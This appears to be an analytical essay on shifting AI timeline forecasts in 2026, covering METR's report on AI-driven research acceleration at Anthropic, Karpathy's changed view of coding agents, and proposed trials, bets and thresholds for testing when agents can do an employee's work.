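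Cotra also considered whether agents that could reliably finish 80-hour pieces of work might complete projects of almost any size, with other agents managing them. A month-long project divides fairly naturally into smaller pieces, whereas an hour of debugging is hard to split among several people. Cotra doubted that the approach would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months of skilled work. The Fermat proof in August succeeded in much this way, but mathematics is unusually easy to divide into separate statements.

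The AI Futures Project also shortened its forecasts. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company that had an automated coder would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. One reason for the earlier date was that the estimated doubling time for AI time horizons fell from five and a half months to four. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Opus 4.6 and decided that an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of one year instead of three. That decision is a judgement about what the job requires, not a measurement, and at a four-month doubling time it alone brings the date forward by about six months.

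The forecasts barely moved in August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted it was unclear which time horizon, if any, corresponds to an automated coder, and began to rely more on estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

### Karpathy's reversal

In the October 2025 interview, Karpathy said that autocomplete, in which a model suggests the next bit of code as the programmer types, was his "sweet spot". His view changed quickly. On 26 December, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and that he could perhaps be ten times as powerful if he learned to combine the new tools (Alberto, 2026, *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic*).

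In January 2026, Karpathy said he had gone from 80% manual coding and 20% agents in November to the reverse in December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He called this the biggest change to how he works in about two decades of programming. In February he wrote that coding agents "basically didn’t work before December and basically work since", though he added that there were "a number of asterisks" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

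By Karpathy's account, coding agents didn't work in October, as he had said at the time, but he was wrong about how long it would take to fix them. He had forecast a decade, and for coding it took about two months. Willison and many other programmers disagree that coding agents didn't work in October, since they had found them useful well before December.

In January he still advised anyone working on code that mattered to watch the agents "like a hawk". They made wrong assumptions and built on them, failed to ask for clarification, and wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. In October he had asked for agents that make fewer assumptions and ask when unsure, and he evidently still didn't have them. The main benefit for him was that he could take on projects he would otherwise have skipped, which fits METR's finding that people gain more speed than value.

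Karpathy withdrew his judgement that coding agents don't work, but only for supervised use and, increasingly, for delegated tasks whose results are checked. His evidence came from programming, so it does not show that an agent can do general office work for months, remember what colleagues tell it and improve with practice, which is what he had meant by an employee or intern.

His later remarks are broader and give no new date for an AI employee. In spring 2026 he told an audience at the investment firm Sequoia that language models had become "a new programmable layer for digital work", with agents carrying out larger digital tasks (Buntz, 2026, *Why Anthropic hired OpenAI co-founder and Software 3.0 proponent Karpathy*). He joined Anthropic on 19 May. In his announcement, he called the next few years of work on language models "especially formative" (The Decoder, *Prominent AI researcher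 Andrej Karpathy picks Anthropic over former home OpenAI*).

The job itself may be more informative. Karpathy is building a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In October 2025 he doubted that AI would soon speed up its own development, and he presumably doubts it less now. Because he works for a company that sells agents, his statements since May deserve more caution than those from January and February.

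### METR's report from inside Anthropic

Most of the November revisions relied on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. They saw test scores for unreleased models, staff surveys and figures on computing power, and they interviewed about 15 people.

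Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's main conclusions. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Its main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

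*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. The estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, one could still argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace.

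METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which he said the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster too. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it depends on Anthropic for access, and one of the report's authors received and declined a job offer from the company during the project.

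OpenAI's figures show much less acceleration than Anthropic's. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI used a measure similar to METR's and found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. OpenAI also published richer data than METR could. The two companies' rates of progress may differ, or the choice of benchmarks may explain part of the acceleration at Anthropic.

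Staff at Anthropic believe the effect on their own work is far larger. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, users of the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Programmers in METR's first trial overestimated such gains. Even a real twelvefold gain in productivity would speed up progress by much less than that, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI can't supply more of that by working faster.

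The report describes people using AI very effectively while supervising it and checking the work they delegate. METR heard that the speedup comes mainly from AI assisting researchers rather than working on its own, though it saw signs that AI's independent contributions would soon matter more. In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research, with no people needed, by the end of 2026. That now looks very unlikely, which is consistent with the forecast.

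### The revisions of autumn 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within a week of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They found that the speedup was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although the benchmarks they had graded were behind it.

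The group now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. A company would rather have such a system and no human researchers than the best human team and no AI. Kokotajlo previously gave even odds of this happening before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median was around 2030. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all office work before 2028.

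They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress gave the second half of 2027, while extending Anthropic staff's reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. When they restricted their full model to cases that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. All these methods depend heavily on data from Anthropic, and some on self-reports, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting.

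Patel moved even further. On the Limitless Podcast in 2025, he gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. Earlier in 2026, he would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. But *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

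AI's progress in mathematics did much to persuade Patel. Two years earlier he had asked Amodei why models that knew so much couldn't connect ideas from different fields and discover something new. By autumn 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, including a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel concedes Ord's point that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. He replies that AI research needs these abilities less than mathematics does, because companies mostly want to know whether a new method trains a better model, which they can test. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that someone could have invented it two years earlier from known ideas.

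He also cites figures from the companies. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" over 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the researchers who used coding agents most went from using about $1,000 worth a day to over $7,000 during the summer. These figures measure how much the companies rely on agents, not how good the results are.

Patel's critics doubt that AI research is as easy to check as he thinks. One reader, Cindy Wu, argued that most of the work is turning vague goals into measures a model can't game. Patel replied that some good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and that general improvements show up on many measures at once. Epoch AI's November test supports the critics to some extent, since models doing research reused existing ideas and stuck with their first attempt. A system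 that improves models mainly by persisting and connecting ideas would have to do better.

Patel has not changed his view of today's agents. On 24 November, he said they were still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but "can’t be my video editor". He now expects AI researchers, most of them AIs themselves, to soon give agents the learning abilities they lack.

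The most alarming forecast comes from Paul Christiano, who co-invented a standard method for training chatbots and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. According to Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks that if nobody slows down, there is a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government will exist within a year. In his lectures, published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he argues that AI is starting to automate AI research as it has already automated mathematics.

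People who run AI companies also expect short waits. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that AI could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028 at over 60%. The Free Press Journal reported in October that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. His co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, Digg reported in November. Legg has changed his forecast less than most, having given roughly even odds of AGI by 2028 for more than a decade.

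### The case for a longer wait

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he told Kokotajlo that their main disagreement was about the "software-only singularity". In that scenario, AI improves AI using roughly the same chips and data as before, and each improvement helps it find the next, until ten years of progress takes perhaps six months. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance of happening within three years, while Kokotajlo thinks it is more likely than not.

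The process takes off if AI gets better at finding improvements faster than they get harder to find. Suppose the first round of AI-led research produces one extra year's worth of progress, and each further round produces 70% as much as the one before. The total will never exceed about 3.3 years. If each round instead produces 30% more than the one before, six rounds will produce almost 13 years' worth.

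METR's report can't show which of these is closer to the truth, because a doubled pace could be the start of either. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its researchers changed their minds about bottlenecks several times as they learned more, and Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis. Erdil's position is therefore compatible with everything METR published.

He still expects progress. He thinks that by the end of 2027, AI will beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. That would be a large step for agents that still struggle to improve at a board game through practice. He works at the same company as Hassabis and Legg, so inside knowledge alone can't explain why some people expect AGI so soon.

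Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* found a gap between benchmarks and company records, and that gap also counts against forecasts such as *AI 2027*. He used hardly any data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published comparable records. His evidence is about tasks at OpenAI and Google, whereas METR measured the pace of improvement at Anthropic, so Naam and METR could both be right.

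Surveys of AI researchers used to give much later dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that they could fully automate every occupation by 2116. Those dates are 69 years apart, although the two questions sound almost the same. The survey is too old to be a guide to current opinion.

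### What the forecasts are about

The forecasts of 2026 also describe different achievements, so their dates aren't directly comparable.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Nearest standard of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Software tasks of over 100 hours, at 50% success | End of 2026 | Checked delegation |
| Kokotajlo | AI that replaces a company's AI researchers | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 | Employee standard, in one job |
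| Clark | AI that builds its own successor | Over 60% by the end of 2028 | Employee standard, in one job |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can automate all office work | 35% to 65% before 2028 | Employee standard, in all office jobs |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 | Employee standard, roughly |
| Hassabis | AI with all human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years | Employee standard |
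| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Above the employee standard |
| Christiano | Superintelligence that could overthrow a government | One in three within a year | Far above the employee standard |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 | Above the employee standard |

None of the forecasts in the table is about unchecked completion. The web shop most wants to know when it can release an agent's fix without anyone reading it, and a date for superintelligence doesn't help much with that.

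The short forecasts for office work also depend on the forecasts for AI research. Patel and Kokotajlo expect AI to take over AI research first, and then to quickly remove the remaining weaknesses, including slow learning from experience. They don't claim that today's agents are close to doing an accountant's job. If AI takes over research later than they expect, or if removing those weaknesses requires years of work in real offices, AI accountants will also arrive later. Karpathy's original date of about 2035 is eight years later than Kokotajlo's for AI taking over AI research, but five years earlier than Erdil's for full automation.

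## What observations would show which side is right?

Many proposed tests and bets could come out the same way whether useful agents are here or a decade away. To be testable, a claim about useful agents has to specify the range of tasks, the success rate, the amount of supervision, the cost compared with a person, and the date.

The best test of Karpathy's forecast would be to give an agent one employee's real work for a year and have people grade the results without knowing whether the agent or a person produced them. A few hundred tasks would be enough to distinguish a 95% success rate from a 99% one.

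### Making a forecast testable

Nobody can grade the forecast "useful agents are about a decade away" as it stands, because each side could point to whichever agents and jobs suited it. *2025 in AI predictions* reviews a similarly vague forecast, Elon Musk's claim that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". It calls the claim mostly false but hard to evaluate, because AI's abilities are so uneven.

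The web shop's payment specialist can make the forecast more precise, first by settling which tasks it covers. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes agents completing very large programming jobs whose results are easy and inexpensive to check. A test limited to such jobs would favour the near view, so the forecast should cover everything that reaches the specialist, including unclear requests and angry customers.

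The success rate could be 99%, counting a task as a failure if it contains a mistake that costs the shop more than $500 or forces someone to redo the work. People fail at even trivial tasks about 1% of the time, according to the research METR cites.

The test should also limit how much human supervision the agent gets. The shop's owner, for example, might allow two hours of help a week. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) rates the automation of AI research tasks from 0 to 5. At level 3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it does most of the task from a general request, and a person corrects and approves the work. Level 5 means "end to end with little or no human involvement". An agent could succeed at level 3 and fail at level 5 on the same task.

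The model, the owner's time and the agent's mistakes should together cost less than employing the specialist. Otherwise a developer could pass the test by spending $1,000 to handle each refund.

The last part is the date, such as the end of 2029. Forecasters should also give a probability, because "about a decade" leaves some chance of success much sooner. Someone who expects such agents in 2035 might put the chance at 10%, while someone who expects AI to automate office work before 2028 should put it far higher.

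The forecast is now that by the end of 2029, an agent will have done a payment specialist's work for a year, completing at least 99% of tasks without a serious mistake, with at most two hours of help a week, and for less than the specialist costs. Karpathy has never endorsed this version, and another version could give a different answer. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, the choice of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

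### Would anyone hire it?

Karpathy's comparison with an intern resembles an older idea, the "employment test" of Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) says programs pass this test if they could automate economically important jobs. Karpathy made the question more personal by asking Patel when he would prefer to have Claude or Codex do his employees' work.

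An employer's preference reflects reliability, cost and trust together. But a refusal doesn't show what the agent lacked. One employer may turn an agent down because it makes mistakes, and another because it can't connect to the company's bank.

In 2025, Anthropic reported on a Claude agent, nicknamed Claudius, that had run a small vending business in its office for about a month. The company concluded, "We would not hire Claudius," because the agent had made too many mistakes. The test has an advantage over most others because the work was real. But a month is too short to show whether an agent can learn a job, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge, because it sells agents.

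Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) comes closer to a testable claim. An employee gave agents three tasks from their own job: rebuilding an interactive economic model, writing a newsletter article from supplied data, and publishing a finished article on two websites. An agent passes if the employee would want to use the result. It also gets two rounds of comments on the writing task, which came to about forty comments in the first trial. The employee estimated a 5% chance that an agent would pass the writing task by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by about the start of 2029.

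These terms specify the tasks, the supervision and the dates, but not the cost. One good article wouldn't show how often an agent could write another. The employee also warns that the job would change as agents took over parts of it. The staff would concentrate on asking good follow-up questions during the recording if Claude thought of better podcast questions than they did. A task list written in 2026 could exaggerate how much of the job an agent can do in 2029, so a trial should use whatever work arrives at the time.

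### Milestones in AI research

Forecasting groups define their milestones more carefully, but these mostly concern work inside AI companies. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines an automated coder as an AI that can match the productivity of a company's human programmers working without AI, while running on its own and using at most 5% of the company's computing power.

By the AI Futures Project's newer definition (2026), the company only has to value the AI more than its engineers, so it could still depend heavily on people. For example, if its output would fall by 60% without its engineers and by 70% without AI, it would rather lose the engineers. Cotra calls this stage "parity". It comes after "adequacy", when AI can make at least some progress without people, and before "supremacy", when removing the people would increase output.

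These definitions separate stages that are all called "automation". But no company is likely to dismiss its engineers just to find out which stage it has reached, so someone will have to estimate it. The web shop also can't use 5% of a leading AI company's computing power.

The AI Futures Project's broadest milestone before superintelligence covers ordinary office work. To meet it, an AI must be able to "fully automate 95% of remote work jobs in the US", given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. An agent that could do half of those jobs would fall far short of this milestone but would already meet Karpathy's standard in many occupations.

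### Questions on forecasting platforms

Some forecasting questions use the result of an existing test as their answer. Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* will resolve to the "highest reported automation rate" in official releases as of 31 December 2026. The wording is clear and people grade the projects, but the answer also depends on when the organizers last tested new models.

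Manifold's *In what year will Remote Labor Index automation rate reaches 80%?* can't test a ten-year forecast because its last option, "2030 or later", also covers the case in which the rate never reaches 80%. Someone who expects the rate to reach 80% in 2035 has to choose the same answer as someone who expects that it never will.

Other questions have unclear terms or set the bar too high to be informative:

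- Manifold's *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?* uses a phrase from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. One user couldn't tell whether it meant the automation of basically all remote work or something weaker.
- Manifold's *Will AI automate all remote jobs* requires that by January 2027 people are "no longer needed for any aspect" of remote jobs that the law doesn't reserve for humans. One surviving job is enough for a "no", which would therefore reveal almost nothing about agents.

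The forecasting platform Metaculus asks about employment instead. *Labor Automation Tournament* (christian, 2026) describes 93 questions on jobs, wages, AI adoption and other topics. In Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, the median forecast is that overall US employment will rise 1% by 2027 and fall 4% by 2035. Employment is well measured, but it depends on how widely AI is adopted as well as on what it can do, so flat employment could mean that either is limited. One forecaster there expects only slow effects on employment at first because of both "limitations of the technology and slow AI adoption".

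### Public bets

Bets have stricter terms because the loser has to pay. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks for a bet made in December 2024 between Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert.

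Three of the tasks are to write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays and make Nobel-calibre discoveries. The other seven aren't enough for Brundage to win, so AI must also achieve at least one of these. Almost no employee could do any of these three, so Gary Marcus could win the bet even in a world full of useful agents. The suggested limit for each task is also generous, at $1 million of computing plus ten person-weeks of effort. An AI that wrote a sound legal brief within that limit might still not be worth using at a law firm.

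Economic bets test the dispute even less directly. Under the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession won't settle the bet. Karpathy told Patel that he expects growth to stay at roughly 2%, its rate over the past two and a half centuries, even with AGI. If he is right about growth, MacAskill's side will lose even if agents work well.

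The writer Freddie deBoer, in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, offered to bet that the economy would remain normal for three years. The conditions listed on Manifold include that in February 2029 US unemployment is no higher than 18% and no occupational category has lost half of its jobs. Agents could take over much office work without breaking any of these limits, and a severe depression could break one even if AI played no part in it.

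The most carefully worded condition comes from an older bet, which ran to the end of 2025 and appears in Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. It required a robot to "reliably" wash dishes, take them out of an ordinary dishwasher and stack them in a cabinet, without breaking any and in less than 120% of the time an average person takes. Even here, the bettors left out the robot's cost and didn't say how often it had to succeed to count as reliable.

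### Results that would decide between the two views

The two sides apply different standards of usefulness, so no single result can settle the whole dispute. The thresholds in the table are new proposals that neither side has accepted. A result between the two thresholds would leave the question open.

| Standard | Best available measure | Favours the near view | Favours the decade view | Visible by | Likeliest way to be misled |
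|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised use | Randomized trials in which each person works with or without agents for months | At least 20% more accepted work per hour, in office work as well as programming | A gain of less than 5% | End of 2027 | Selected tasks: people hold back the work that suits agents best |
| Checked delegation | Remote Labor Index, with human judges | Automation rate of at least 50% | Automation rate below 25% | End of 2027 | AI judges: they accept work that a client would reject |
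| Unchecked completion | Share of AA-AnalystAgent questions answered correctly on all five attempts, plus audits of live work | At least 98% on both | Below 90% on either | End of 2028 | Training to the test: developers train on very similar questions |
| Employee standard | A year of one employee's work, with blind grading | At least 99% of tasks without a serious mistake, improvement with experience, and a lower cost than the employee | 95% or less, or no improvement with experience | End of 2029 | Hidden human help: the vendor's engineers quietly repair the agent's work |

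For supervised use, the thresholds are based on what the agents cost. A programmer paid $150 an hour costs about $25,000 a month. A 5% gain is worth $1,250 a month, which a heavy user can easily spend on agents, while a 20% gain is worth $5,000. Karpathy already accepts this standard for most of his own programming, so the result would matter most for other office work.

Checked delegation breaks even at the 50% threshold if running the agent and checking its work together cost half as much as hiring a person. If the automation rate kept growing at its pace from the first half of 2026, it would reach a little over 40% by the end of 2027. A rate still below 25% by then would mean progress had slowed to about a third of that pace.

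METR puts the minimum reliability at 98% for work that nobody checks, if errors are critical and hard to detect. The first of Karpathy's nines is 90% reliability, so an agent that fails more than one time in ten hasn't reached it.

The employee threshold of 99% is roughly the reliability of a careful person. An agent at 95% would make serious mistakes five times as often. A trial that ends in 2029 can start in 2028, which is after the shortest forecasts expect AI to have automated office work but well before 2035.

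Keeping a test secret only partly protects against training to it. In an interview with Epoch AI, Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, said that a laboratory might happen to buy training material that closely resembles the hidden questions. His colleague Tom Adamczewski said that in 2020 he would have expected AI that could answer expert-level science questions to affect the economy far more than it did. Because high scores on one kind of task can be a poor guide to performance on others, the table pairs the test of unchecked work with audits of live work.

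### A year of one person's work

Suppose the web shop is part of a larger firm that agrees to run the trial. Before the trial starts, the firm writes down what counts as a serious mistake, how much help the agent may have, and how many failures it will tolerate. An agent then takes over the payment specialist's work, except for a random quarter of the tasks, which go to an experienced person for comparison. Nobody may remove a task because it proves awkward.

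Agents have to be tested on live work. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of GDPval's tasks are written as if a date that has now passed were still in the future. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, and an agent with web access can now look up what happened. A firm that tested its agent on last year's emails would give it the same advantage.

For every task, the firm logs:

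- the original request and everything the agent could read
- the versions of the model and scaffold
- each action the agent took, and what the run cost
- every minute of human help, including help from the vendor's staff
- any refund, complaint or correction in the following 90 days

An assistant puts all the results into the same format and removes names and times. Two specialists from outside the team grade each one, and if they disagree, a third decides. The International Mathematical Olympiad has done something similar. Burnham told Epoch AI that Google submitted its AI's solutions anonymously and that they were marked twice, like the students' work. The firm's graders should also guess who did each task. If they guess much better than chance, the grading wasn't blind. They grade again after 90 days, because a wrong refund rule may look fine at first.

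The firm will probably switch to a better model during the year, and the improvement could look like learning. So a second copy of the agent also does a random sample of the tasks, using the same model but only the notes from the first week. The firm doesn't use this copy's results. If the experienced copy does clearly better by the end of the year, its experience must have helped. Epoch AI used the same logic when it compared agents that had played ten board games with agents that had played two.

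Graders can't settle who is responsible for an agent's mistakes, a question Willison considered the main obstacle to treating agents as employees. But the firm can at least record whether the vendor or an insurer agrees to pay for the agent's errors.

The closer two agents' success rates are, the more tasks the firm needs to tell them apart. With 180 independent tasks, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time makes 1.8 serious mistakes on average, and one that succeeds 95% of the time makes nine. If the firm passes any agent that makes four or fewer, a 95% agent will pass about one time in twenty, and a 99% agent will fail about one time in twenty-eight. Telling a 99% agent from a 90% agent with similar confidence takes about 60 tasks, while telling it from a 98% agent takes about 1,600.

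Real tasks aren't independent. If the agent misunderstands how a certain bank handles refunds, it may get every refund from that bank wrong. If tasks come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the firm needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many tasks. Groups of four with a correlation of 0.5 raise the number from 180 to 450. If each task takes a person three hours, a working year of 2,000 hours contains about 670 tasks, and about 500 of them would go to the agent. One year is therefore just long enough to tell 95% from 99% here, but too short in a job made up of week-long projects.

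Graders make mistakes as well. If they wrongly reject 2% of good work, a 99% agent will seem to succeed only 97% of the time, and with 180 tasks it will fail the four-mistake limit more often than it passes. The person's quarter of the work will also include wrongly rejected results, so the firm can look into them before it blames the agent. Grading is also the main expense. If each result takes 20 minutes, two graders will spend about 450 hours on the year's work, not counting the second look after 90 days.
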